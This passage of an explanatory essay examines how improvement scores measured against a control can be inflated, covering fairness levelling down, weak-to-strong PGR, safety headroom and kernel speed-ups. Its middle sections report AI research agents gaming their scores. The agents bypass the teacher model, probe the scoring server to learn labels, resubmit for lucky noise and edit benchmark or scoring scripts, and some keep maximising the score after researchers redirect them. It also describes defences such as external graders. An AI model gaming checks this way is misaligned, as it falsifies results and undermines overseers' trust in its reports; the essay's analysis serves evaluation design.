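| Reweighting | 72.29 → 67.41 | 57.09 → 59.74 | 15.20 → 7.67 | 89.52 → 89.06 |
| Domain-independent training | 72.29 → 75.61 | 57.09 → 66.05 | 15.20 → 9.56 | 89.52 → 88.93 |
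| Adaptive g-SMOTE | 73.88 → 74.06 | 61.34 → 59.78 | 12.54 → 14.28 | 90.14 → 90.36 |

The gap penalty is the clearest case of training on a difference, because it adds the squared gap between the groups' average scores to the loss. It cut the measured gap by 70%, but the worse-served group lost 9 points and the better-served group lost almost 18. The accuracy gap widened from 4.3 to 6.6 points.

Reweighting raised the true positive rate for the worse-served group but lowered it for the other, and domain-independent training raised it for both, so not every method levelled down on this measure. But all seven existing methods that Zietlow and colleagues tested lowered accuracy for the worse-served group. A classifier can find more true positives by labelling more cases positive, which also produces more false positives, so neither true positive rate nor accuracy is sufficient alone.

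Zietlow and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the networks. A large network learns its training images almost perfectly, so it is about equally accurate for both groups on those images, and a fairness penalty has little real inequality to correct. The inequality appears on new images, because the network generalises less well for one group. Methods that use only training images can't measure that problem, but they can still reduce the gap by making the network worse, since a network that guesses at random has no gap.

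The paper's own method, adaptive g-SMOTE, finds the group with the lowest accuracy on held-out images and generates extra training images for it. It is the only method in the table that improved the worse-served group's accuracy, and also the only one that widened the gap. The improvement was only 0.22 points, and the group's true positive rate fell, so the result is weak evidence for the method, but it is a good illustration of how ranking methods by a gap can mislead.

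### Fewer people see the advertisement

Levelling down has also occurred outside research datasets. In 2022, Meta settled a US government case about discriminatory housing advertisements by agreeing to make each advertisement's audience resemble the pool of people eligible to see it. Meta's system adjusts the bids it makes on advertisers' behalf to bring the race and gender makeup of the audience closer to that of the eligible pool.

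Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, with the system on for one advertisement in each pair and off for the other. With the system on, the racial difference fell from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. That result is somewhat circular, because Imana and colleagues couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible pool and estimated them from the advertisements run with the system on.

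Their reach figures don't have this problem. The system reduced the number of people who saw an advertisement by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12.02%. They broke down the results by group for a hair product, which Meta normally shows more often to Black women. In four of six pairs, both groups being compared saw the advertisement less. These were small campaigns of $20 each, and the paired advertisements went to separate audiences, so some of the variation may come from competition with other advertisers.

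The loss was avoidable, because Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the budget between groups, and this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates another possible remedy, which equalises access while keeping the total number of times an advertisement appears fixed. In the simulations, women gained and men lost, and the platform bore more of the cost.

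### When equality can justify a loss

Strict egalitarians think equality is valuable in itself, so that closing a gap makes things better in at least one respect even if nobody benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite one group of researchers who see no obvious reason why some people should face a higher chance of prediction errors than others. The standard reply to strict egalitarianism, the levelling-down objection, is that an outcome can't be better if it is better for no one. Most egalitarians avoid the objection by valuing welfare as well as equality.

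The better arguments for accepting a loss depend on what is being distributed. If a college can't afford to fund women's sport as generously as it has funded men's, fairness may require cutting the men's budget. University places are similar, because a place given to one applicant can't go to another. Cancer detection is different, because missing a tumour in one patient doesn't help to find one in another.

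Making a group worse off can also be a way to apply pressure. When a lawsuit challenged same-sex marriage in Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licences until the courts settled the matter. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly hold back performance for a favoured group, to give a company a commercial reason to fix its system for everyone. But this requires a deliberate decision with a stated purpose. They argue that levelling down in machine learning is usually unintentional and often invisible, so these justifications seldom apply.

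### Worst-group objectives and minimum rates

Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a classifier by its error on the group it serves worst. A developer can train for this directly by choosing the classifier that solves

min<sub>classifier</sub> max<sub>group</sub> P(prediction is wrong | group)

Harming the better-served group can't improve worst-group accuracy. When Zietlow and colleagues divided people by both gender and the attribute being predicted, adaptive g-SMOTE raised accuracy for the worst of the four groups from 61.74% to 68.06%. The gap in true positives fell from 21.99 to 12.27 points, and overall accuracy fell from 87.37% to 85.77%. Targeting the worst group mattered, because generating extra images without doing so barely changed its accuracy (61.84%).

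However, a worst-group score can improve while other groups get worse, as when two groups go from 90% and 70% to 71% each. The score can also mislead if the measure is poorly chosen, because a classifier that always predicts positive has a perfect true positive rate in every group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead. Developers decide the minimum performance every group should get, for example that a screening system must find at least 85% of cancers in each group, and then look for the most accurate system that meets it. In a test on census data, predicting who has a high income, the researchers raised the minimum rate of positive predictions step by step. The worse-off group's rate rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together.

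This approach loses more accuracy for the same degree of equality, because it rules out changes to the better-off group that would sacrifice less accuracy. It also depends on a sensible minimum. More than three-quarters of the people in the census data did not have a high income, so a very high minimum would force the classifier to make many false predictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues regard the need to choose the minimum as an advantage, because it makes developers discuss which harms are acceptable instead of leaving the decision to an algorithm.

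### What changes when somebody optimises the score

When nobody optimises a difference, a weak control is usually an accident or a questionable choice, and it may distort the score in either direction. Training on the difference makes thousands of small changes in the direction that improves the score, so even a slight advantage to lowering the control can accumulate.

Optimising a score also changes what it is evidence of. Before DPO, a wide margin is some evidence that a model favours good answers, but afterwards it mainly shows that training widened the margin. Likewise, a small gap after fairness training mainly shows that training narrowed the gap, especially when it is measured on the training data.

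Preference margins and group gaps need different checks. A group gap can't go below zero, and reporting both groups' results is enough to reveal the harm from levelling down. The margin in DPO can grow without limit, and the harm may lie in answers other than the preferred and rejected ones. Reporting both log-probabilities would show that a preferred refusal had become less likely, but not whether the model now refuses in other words or complies with the request.

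## Improvement scores when an AI agent does the research

Preference training and fairness training can lower a control score only by changing a model's weights. An AI agent that does research can also read files, write code and run it, so it can sometimes lower the baseline score without doing any research. If the baseline is a number in a file that the agent can edit, the agent can change the number. If a script in the agent's workspace times a baseline program, the agent can slow the program down or rewrite the script.

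Companies now give AI agents whole research problems and a score to raise. The score usually measures improvement over a starting point, either as the share of a gap that the agent's method closes or as a speed-up. Both measures use a control, so it matters who can change it.

### Performance gap recovered

AI safety researchers want to know whether people will be able to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues studied this with a weak model in place of the person. They fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a stronger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the strong model on correct labels and called its performance the ceiling. Their score is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

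PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here s is the student's performance, w is the weak teacher's and c is the ceiling. A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1.

PGR is normalised using the teacher's score, w, as the baseline, so lowering w raises PGR for any student below the ceiling if the student's score stays the same. But the teacher also supplies the student's labels, and a worse teacher will usually produce a worse student. PGR stays the same if the student loses (1 − PGR) times as many points as the teacher, and it rises if the student loses fewer.

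| Change | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 | 80 | 90 | 0.50 |
| Worse teacher, student slightly worse | 60 | 77 | 90 | 0.57 |
| Worse teacher, student unaffected | 60 | 80 | 90 | 0.67 |
| Badly trained ceiling model | 70 | 80 | 85 | 0.67 |

A bad teacher raises the score most for a student that barely uses the teacher's labels, because that student's own performance hardly drops. This is a problem because the score is meant to measure how well weak supervision works.

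Using a weaker teacher can be legitimate, since it makes the problem harder and may better represent people supervising a very capable system. But if two methods used different teachers, their PGRs don't show which is better.

The ceiling is the score from one way of training the strong model, so it can be beaten. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports a method whose students beat the ceiling by an average of 0.11 points on the kind of data they had trained on. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), some weak teachers beat the ceiling, which makes PGR invalid. With a teacher at 90, a ceiling at 89 and a student at 88, the formula gives a PGR of 2, although the student scores below both.

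A small gap also makes PGR too sensitive to small changes in student accuracy. One ceiling in that paper was 7.4% accuracy on school mathematics, so the gap was at most 7.4 points, and each extra point of student accuracy added at least 0.135 to PGR.

### Nine agents and a best score of 0.97

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train the student. The agents were nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own sandbox and a deliberately vague starting direction, and they could share code and findings. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion.

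Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

The researchers removed all labels from the sandboxes. An agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. Wen and colleagues don't state who fixed the teacher and ceiling values, but the design implies that they did. Without labels, an agent could neither measure the teacher's accuracy nor train a ceiling model, and it submitted only predictions. With both values fixed, PGR is the student's accuracy on another scale, so an agent could not have raised it by changing the control.

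The human result of 0.23 also serves as a fairly weak control for the claim that agents outperform researchers. The two researchers tuned published methods for a week, while the agents could invent their own and had far more hours. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge turned the test set into a validation set. Some of the 0.97 therefore probably comes from picking methods that happened to suit those test examples.

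Selection can't explain most of it, though. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, with no changes except to its settings. The second method tested scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the model's own preferences well enough, because its choices between answers were too weak to correct the labels. Anthropic calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tried on the production system.

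### Cheating around the teacher and the test

The agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the student choose it without consulting the teacher.
- On code, where the task was to judge whether a program was correct, agents worked out which programs came from the same model and which models were more often right.
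- Agents also ran the programs against tests of their own and read off the answers.
- Some trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best, and used it to train the next generation.
- Some used the scoring server to discover the correct labels.

The last trick works because each example has only two possible labels. An agent submits its predictions, changes one of them and submits again. If PGR rises, the new label is right, and if it falls, the old label was right. With n test examples, a single corrected prediction raises PGR by 1/(n(c − w)), which is small but visible if the server reports enough decimal places. The agents used this only on the five examples they were least sure about.

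All these tricks raised the student's score without changing the two reference values. The first three also bypassed weak supervision, so a high PGR no longer showed that the student had learned from its teacher. Subtracting the teacher's accuracy doesn't remove the gain from a shortcut that the teacher never used. A second control that used only the shortcut, such as always choosing the most common answer, would have shown how much of the gain came from it.

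Anthropic detected these entries and disqualified them. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the cheating only when agents were allowed around ten across hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

### Safety headroom closed

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger study with a similar score. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap that training closed between the untrained model's safety score and the maximum of 1. A separate evaluator loaded each trained model and ran the tests, so the agents could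 not alter either value.

The researchers chose the baseline for each behaviour by considering only models that scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety benchmark for that behaviour, then picking the one with the most room to improve. The lower limit is sensible, since a model may score near zero because it can't do the task at all.

Agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores on three to five benchmarks, which is low if any one score is close to zero. If a method closes 0.90, 0.90 and 0.01 of the headroom on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.60 but the geometric mean is 0.20. On all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never optimised for.

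A model can become safer by becoming less capable, so each method also had to pass tests of academic knowledge (300 questions), school mathematics (200) and instruction following (200). The evaluator rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the untrained model's.

With so few questions, the intervals are wide, and a drop usually passed unless it exceeded about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for the reported method on all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but if each result had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 tries. Some runs used the same model, so they weren't fully independent, but the loss was very probably real. Chen and colleagues accept that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

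The check could have caught smaller drops with the same data. It required two intervals not to overlap, which takes a larger drop than testing the difference directly. For a model that gets around 70% of 200 questions right, the intervals separate at a drop of about 13 points, while an ordinary test of the difference would detect a drop of about 9.

The comparison with people again used a weak control. Experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Ideas that failed the capability check counted as zero, and on three of the seven behaviours no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

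### Speed-ups

Agents also do a lot of work on making programs faster. The usual score is

speed-up = t<sub>old</sub> / t<sub>new</sub>

where t<sub>old</sub> is the time the reference program takes and t<sub>new</sub> is the time the agent's version takes. This is a ratio, but its logarithm is a difference, log t<sub>old</sub> − log t<sub>new</sub>. Doubling the reference's time therefore raises the score exactly as much as halving the new program's time.

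The size of the test problem can change the measured speed-up even if neither program changes. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* revises a benchmark in which models write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. Dozens of the benchmark's original problems finished within microseconds, so much of the measured time was the fixed time it takes to launch a kernel. Suppose a launch takes 10 microseconds, and the computation takes 4 microseconds in the old kernel and 1 in the new one. The new kernel computes four times as fast, but the measured speed-up is only 14/11, or 1.27. If a bigger problem makes both computations take a thousand times as long, the measured speed-up is 4,010/1,010, or 3.97.

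Small problems can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose each kernel launch takes 10 microseconds, and the new program combines the old program's five launches into one. If the computation takes 10 microseconds in both, the speed-up is 60/20, or 3. If it takes 10,000 microseconds, the speed-up falls to 1.004. The threefold speed-up is real for anyone who runs the small problem, but it is little evidence of the quality of the computation. In the revised benchmark, the tiny problems are larger and the slow ones smaller, so that most take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One simple operation went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

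The choice of reference also affects the score. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests agents on speeding up whole applications and normally compares their results with the unmodified program. As a check, it also used a tougher reference, the same program with standard build and runtime settings applied but no changes to the source code. Against this reference, the overall score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 50.59% to 48.47%. Most of the drop came from GROMACS, a program for simulating molecules, which the model had made 2.18 to 2.21 times as fast. The standard settings alone made it 2.23 times as fast, so the agent achieved no more than a careful user would through configuration. On the other programs, the tougher reference made little difference.

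The AI company Sakana made a bigger correction, lowering its headline speed-up from 3.13 to 1.49. *AutoTuneBench* attributes the drop to a fairer comparison, with no change to the code. It also warns against applying times measured on one computer to another. One configuration made a language model 1.174 times as fast on one machine but only 1.005 times as fast on another of the same hardware model, each measured against that machine's own baseline.

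Hardware limits provide a check on the new time. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision used, so a time below 0.138 milliseconds is impossible. But this check doesn't detect a slow reference. If an honest kernel takes 0.2 milliseconds and somebody slows the reference from 0.2 to 2, the speed-up rises from 1 to 10 and the new time still looks plausible.

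### Has an agent slowed the reference?

Most documented cheating on speed-ups fakes the new program's time. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents reported speed-ups above 1,000 with kernels that did the calculation once, stored the output and returned it on every later run. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) relaxed its rules to see whether agents would exploit fixed inputs. One answer scored 5,309 by storing its result, but its speed-up on new inputs was 20. The benchmark's normal version changes the inputs between timed runs and uses a secret seed to generate the inputs for the final grade. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) guards against a related trick, in which a kernel reuses the reference program's output instead of calculating its own.

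*SpecBench* (2026) measures such cheating by comparing the improvement on a public test with the improvement on a private one. This catches programs that do well only on the public test. It might miss a slowed reference if both tests used it, because both improvements would be inflated.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives the closest account of an agent degrading the control. The agent was asked to make a matrix multiplication program four times as fast. It barely changed the program, but edited the benchmark script to cut the number of timed runs from ten to two and add 50 milliseconds to the baseline time. The reported speed-up was 5.1, of which Thaman attributes 4.7 to the edited script. The added 50 milliseconds alone could account for most of this. If both versions take 12 milliseconds, the addition produces a speed-up of 62/12, or about 5.2.

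However, this may not have happened in any particular run. Thaman's main text presents the appendix examples as verbatim excerpts, but the appendix describes them as synthetic reconstructions of patterns that recurred across runs. The examples are some evidence that agents edit benchmark scripts, but much weaker evidence that one has padded a baseline.

Slowing the reference is possible, but nobody appears to have published an original log of an agent doing it. Agents may have little need to, because they have to submit a new program anyway, and a program that returns a stored answer can be almost arbitrarily fast without any edits to protected files.

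### Scoring outside the workspace

One defence is to keep the scoring code where the agent can't reach it. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested this on three machine-learning tasks in which the agent's workspace contained the script that calculated its score. They compared four arrangements: no protection, scoring with an untouched copy of the code kept outside the workspace, blocking access to test data during training, and both protections.

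The first experiments used two scripted attacks, one that edited the scorer and one that read the test data. Without protection, both succeeded in every episode. External scoring stopped only the scorer edits, locking the test files stopped only the reading of test data, and using both protections together stopped both attacks.

They then ran two agent designs, instructing the agents to improve the result and not suggesting that they cheat. The agents tried to change the scoring code in 50% of episodes with each of the two language models, and never read the test data during training. Each model ran the two designs equally often, so one design may have tried to change the scoring code every time and the other never. In that case, 50% would be a poor estimate of how often other agents would do it. With external scoring, the edits no longer affected the result. The median run took about 25%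 to 31% longer, but only about 2% longer for a control agent that changed nothing.

Their score was a plain test result with no baseline to subtract. When the score is a speed-up over a reference program, an agent that can slow the reference can raise its score without touching the scoring script. The reference program therefore has to be stored outside the agent's workspace, as the script is, and the agent must not be able to leave a process running that slows it.

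Thaman tested a broader set of protections on 13 models from 2024 and 2025, including an external grader, protected files, less access to files that weren't needed for the task, and checks on intermediate steps. Together, the protections cut the rate of cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. The external grader and protected files reduced cheating by 41.5%, more than any other single measure. More capable agents may find gaps in the protections that these models missed.

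### Resubmitting until the score goes up

Even a sealed scorer gives noisy results, and agents can exploit the noise by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In Chen and colleagues' study, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those involved such reruns. One reached the top three on its leaderboard.

Arcadia Impact, which does AI safety research, saw the same behaviour when it gave teams of four to six Claude agents a research task and a shared leaderboard. In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape that belong together, so that it could fill in missing parts. The score was accuracy on held-out examples, and the model's coherence had to stay above a minimum.

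Accuracy rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But when the team questioned copies of the agents partway through, they found that one had stopped using the public test and was optimising directly against the held-out score. Another had concluded that the held-out score was mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row. If such scores vary independently around the same average, the best of ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above that average, even if the method hasn't improved.

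The problem was worse in a run where the agents had to collect evidence for a blog post and another language model judged the result. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents had worked out that the judge was inconsistent, so they kept resubmitting the same text. The researchers told them to return to doing good research, but the agents mostly stuck to their original instruction to maximise the score.

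In a third run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. This run went better because their first attempts already reached the maximum score, so the score could not measure further progress. The agents instead built harder tests of their own and used them to improve their methods. The team repeated the run with one fewer agent and got much the same result.

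## Designs that resist the problem

Sealing the scoring code stops an agent from editing its baseline, but a correctly calculated score can still rise because the control got worse. Some remedies change how evaluators combine T and C, which mainly helps against damage to the control or to both scores. Others restrict the choice of control, which helps against weak controls and controls at their floor. We can test these remedies on the four versions of a system from the earlier example, which have target and control scores of 80 and 50, 90 and 50, 80 and 40, and 60 and 15.

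### Reporting both levels

The easiest remedy is to print T and C next to the difference. Readers comparing T = 60 and C = 15 with T = 90 and C = 50 can then see that the larger difference, 45 versus 40, belongs to the worse target score. But two columns don't give a single ranking, so readers still have to decide how much a change in the control matters.

*BEND 2.0* (Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI models that help to design DNA, shows how a large margin over a control can hide a poor score. In one task, a model picks stretches of DNA that should make a gene active in two or three types of cell and keep it inactive in the other nine or ten. The score is the activity in the weakest cell type that should be on, minus the activity in the strongest one that should be off. The best model, AlphaGenome, scored 0.833 higher on average than a control that picked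 at random from sequences designed for the same pattern. But its own average score was −0.096, so the strongest unwanted activity was typically above the weakest wanted activity. The model looked good mainly because the control averaged −0.929.

Levels also matter when people use a gap to choose between models, because the model with the smaller gap can have the higher loss on new data. The generalisation gap is a model's loss on new data minus its loss on training data. A model with a training loss of 1.0 and a gap of 0.1 has a loss of 1.1 on new data, while one with a training loss of 0.2 and a gap of 0.5 has a loss of 0.7.

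### A minimum target score

An evaluator can refuse to score any system whose target is below a threshold T. Setting T = 75 excludes the version with a target of 60 and a control of 15, but the version at 80 and 40 still passes. A developer who starts at 80 and 50 can therefore reach a difference of 40 either by lowering the control to 40 or by raising the target to 90.

The threshold is also arbitrary. A minimum of 60 would admit the damaged version, and a minimum of 85 would reject the starting point.

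A minimum has to apply to the right measure. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a measure of a network's internal activity, which often tracks the generalisation gap, could pick the best network for use on unfamiliar biological data. On data about variants of an enzyme, the networks it picked had lower error than those chosen by ordinary validation in all 20 repetitions. But a typical pick had 99.8% of its units permanently switched off and predicted nearly the same value for every variant. Its error was low because guessing the average happened to work well on these data, but nobody can use such a network to tell which variant is better.

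Excluding networks with too many inactive units removed this apparent win, but excluding those with constant predictions didn't. Nagarsekar and colleagues added these checks after seeing the results, which is understandable because they hadn't foreseen the failure, but a threshold chosen then provides weaker evidence than one chosen beforehand.

### Products, harmonic means and minima

Evaluators often replace subtraction with a formula that gives a high score only when both parts are good. Whether this helps depends on what counts as a good control score. The formula combines T with 100 − C if the control measures a nuisance, such as memorisation, and with C itself if the control measures an ability worth keeping. The table applies both kinds of formula, and two rules explained below, to the four versions.

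| Rule | 80 and 50 | 90 and 50 | 80 and 40 | 60 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T − C | 30 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| T − C, if T is at least 75 | 30 | 40 | 40 | Rejected |
| Product, T(100 − C)/100 | 40 | 45 | 48 | 51 |
| Harmonic mean of T and 100 − C | 62 | 64 | 69 | 70 |
| Minimum of T and 100 − C | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Product, TC/100 | 40 | 45 | 32 | 9 |
| Harmonic mean of T and C | 62 | 64 | 53 | 24 |
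| Minimum of T and C | 50 | 50 | 40 | 15 |
| T − \|C − 50\| | 80 | 90 | 70 | 25 |
| T − max(C, 50) | 30 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab/(a + b), which stays close to the lower of the two. The product, the harmonic mean and the minimum do no better than subtraction when a lower control score counts in a version's favor. The product and the harmonic mean both rank the damaged version first, and the minimum ties it with the version in which only the control got worse. The minimum also stays the same when the target rises from 80 to 90, because the control term is the lower of the two.

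When the formulas credit a high control, none of them rewards damage to it, but they can still reward damage to the target. A version with T = 50 and C = 90 gets a product of 45 and a harmonic mean of 64, the same as the version with the improved target, although its target has fallen by 30 points. The minimum doesn't reward that trade, but it does reward a version at 55 and 55, which has the highest minimum in its row, 55, after losing 25 points on the target.

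### Penalties in both directions

An evaluator can also treat any movement in the control as a cost. If C₀ is the control's original score, the rule is

score = T − λ|C − C₀|

where λ sets how much a point of movement costs. With λ at 1 and C₀ at 50, it ranks the four versions sensibly. Bjerregaard and colleagues use a penalty of this kind when a model has to raise a gene's activity in one cell type and leave it alone in another, since silencing the gene in the second cell type is as much a side effect as activating it. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) likewise penalises an edited robot for departing in either direction from robots retrained without the deleted data.

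Penalising the absolute value of the average change in control scores doesn't work, because gains on some control tasks can cancel losses on others. Taking the absolute change on each task before averaging fixes this, although noise in the individual tasks then adds to the penalty. The penalty is also wrong when the control score should fall. Hewitt and Liang's smaller tagging probe memorised less, and its penalty for doing so would have been 12.2 points.

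A milder version gives no credit for a control below its original level but still charges for a rise:

score = T − max(C, C₀)

In the multi-cell task, Bjerregaard and colleagues cap the credit in this way, so pushing unwanted activity below the level of inactive DNA doesn't raise the score. How well the cap works depends on the value chosen for it. With C₀ at 30 instead of 50, the version at 80 and 40 scores 40 again, the same as the version with the better target.

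### Trade-off curves

All these formulas fix a trade-off between target and control, and changing it can reverse the ranking. Under T − λC with λ = 0.5, the four versions score 55, 65, 60 and 52.5, so the damaged version comes last, but it comes first when λ = 1. It overtakes the version with the improved target when λ passes about 0.86, and nothing in the data makes 1 a better choice than 0.8.

Bjerregaard and colleagues repeat their cell-type test with six penalties, from 0 to 4, and plot the wanted effect against the unwanted one. Readers can look up the result at the level of side effects they would tolerate. The drawback is that the curves of two methods often cross, and then neither method is better overall. If a lower control counts as good, even the four versions can't be fully ranked, because the starting point is the only one for which another version is at least as good on both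 scores and better on one.

The area under the curve restores a single number. If g(x) is the largest target gain a method achieves with a control loss of at most x, then

area = ∫ g(x) dx

from 0 to the largest loss anyone would accept. (S-unlearning, Atil and colleagues' product of forgetting and retention, is the same idea with a single point, since it is the area of a rectangle.) Suppose one method gains 20 points with no loss and never gains more. Another gains nothing until the control has lost 20 points, then gains 40. Over losses from 0 to 50, the areas are 20 × 50 = 1,000 and 40 × 30 = 1,200. The second method wins, although it is useless to anyone who can't accept a 20-point loss. The upper limit of the integral decides this, because stopping at 30 would give areas of 600 and 400.

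### Two numbers can't identify a weak control

A probe that memorises less and a probe trained badly on the random labels can both have T = 80 and C = 40. Any formula that uses only T and C must give them the same score, so if it rewards the first probe for lowering C from 50 to 40, it rewards the second too. Setting a minimum for T makes no difference, because T is 80 in both cases.

Rules that give no credit for a lower control avoid rewarding its degradation, but they also defeat the purpose of measuring a nuisance. They also don't help when the control was weak from the beginning, because C₀ is then too low. Evaluators need information from outside the formula, such as how the control was built and what else it was compared with.

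### Comparison at equal target effect

An intervention can look more selective because it is weaker. Suppose a set of DNA edits changes a gene's activity by 1.0 where the change is wanted and by 1.2 where it isn't, for a score of 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2. Edits half as strong would change activity by 0.5 and 0.6 and score −0.1. The score has improved, but the edits are no more selective.

Bjerregaard and colleagues tested for this. They had AlphaGenome choose single-letter changes to DNA that alter a gene's activity on one version of a sequence while leaving another version alone. Then they built a control that ignored side effects but was otherwise similar:

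1. The control made the same number of edits as AlphaGenome's selective choices at each location and in each cell type.
2. It mixed five ways of choosing edits, some favouring weaker predicted effects on the target and others stronger ones.
3. They fitted the proportions of the mixture using measurements from other locations, so that the control's average effect on the target would match that of the selective choices.

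Across 114 locations, the selective choices had side effects about 35% smaller than the control's, while the average target effects were nearly equal. Edits that were 35% weaker everywhere would have reduced the target effects too. The confidence intervals for the difference in target effects lay entirely within 0.05 units of zero on a base-2 logarithmic scale, or about 3.5% in activity. The selective choices scored higher by 0.196 in one group of repeat measurements and 0.186 in the other, and most of that must have come from smaller side effects.

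The same check gave a less favorable result in the task with two cell types. AlphaGenome's edits scored 0.384, on a scale where making no edit scores zero. The matched control, which ignored the second cell type, scored 0.086 less, or about 0.298, so more than three-quarters of the score could be obtained without trying to be selective. Another model, Enformer, scored 0.290, but its advantage over the matched control was 0.055, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.120, so its score is not clear evidence of selectivity. The matching in this task used predicted target effects, and the measured effects may still have differed.

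Of the four versions, this design catches the one at 60 and 15. That version should be compared with another system whose target is also 60. If general damage that lowers T to 60 usually lowers C to about 20, only 5 points of the version's advantage remain. The design doesn't catch the version at 80 and 40, because its target already equals the starting point's. It also requires producing comparison systems at the right strength, and some target effects may have no match. Luo and colleagues' steering controls follow the same logic, but they are matched on the side effect, which is the effect on unrelated text.

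### Non-inferiority margins

When the control is an ability worth keeping, evaluators can limit how much of it an intervention may destroy. Drug regulators have a well-developed method for this, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). Giving a placebo to patients with a dangerous but treatable illness would be unethical, so researchers often compare a new drug with an existing one and test whether the new drug is not much worse.

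Let L be the loss, meaning the existing drug's benefit minus the new drug's. Researchers choose a margin M before the trial and test

- null hypothesis: L ≥ M
- alternative hypothesis: L < M

The new drug passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for L is below M. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the default assumption is that the loss is too large, and a small or noisy trial will normally fail to overturn it.

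The FDA illustrates the choice of the margin M with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that streptokinase, an existing drug, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. Meeting a margin of 2.1 points would have shown only that reteplase was better than placebo. The FDA required reteplase to keep at least half of the 2.1-point benefit, which gave a margin of 1.05 points. The trial ruled out an increase that large in the death rate compared with streptokinase, and reteplase reached the market.

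Rejecting any version whose control score drops by more than 5 points, then ranking the rest by target score alone, gives the right answer for the four versions if the scores are precise enough. The version at 90 and 50 passes and ranks first, and the versions whose controls lost 10 and 35 points fail. This rule doesn't reward a lower control score, so it would be wrong for a control that measures memorisation.

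#### A non-significant drop

Many evaluations report that a control's drop was not statistically significant. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, explains that this doesn't show that nothing was lost, because a test with too little data can miss a real difference.

Suppose a model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly before an edit and 62% afterwards. If we treat the two runs as independent, the 95% interval for the loss runs from about −1 to 17 points. The drop isn't significant because the interval includes zero, but the model fails a 5-point margin, which requires the whole interval to stay below a 5-point loss. With 20,000 questions and a drop from 70% to 69%, the interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9 points, so the drop is significant but the model passes. Chen and colleagues' capability check rejected a method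 only when a drop was clear, so it could miss a large loss when there were few questions, as in the first example.

AI developers rarely state a margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to its original, and none gave a numerical margin in advance. One reason may be the cost. The number of questions needed is about

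n = (2.49)² × p / M²

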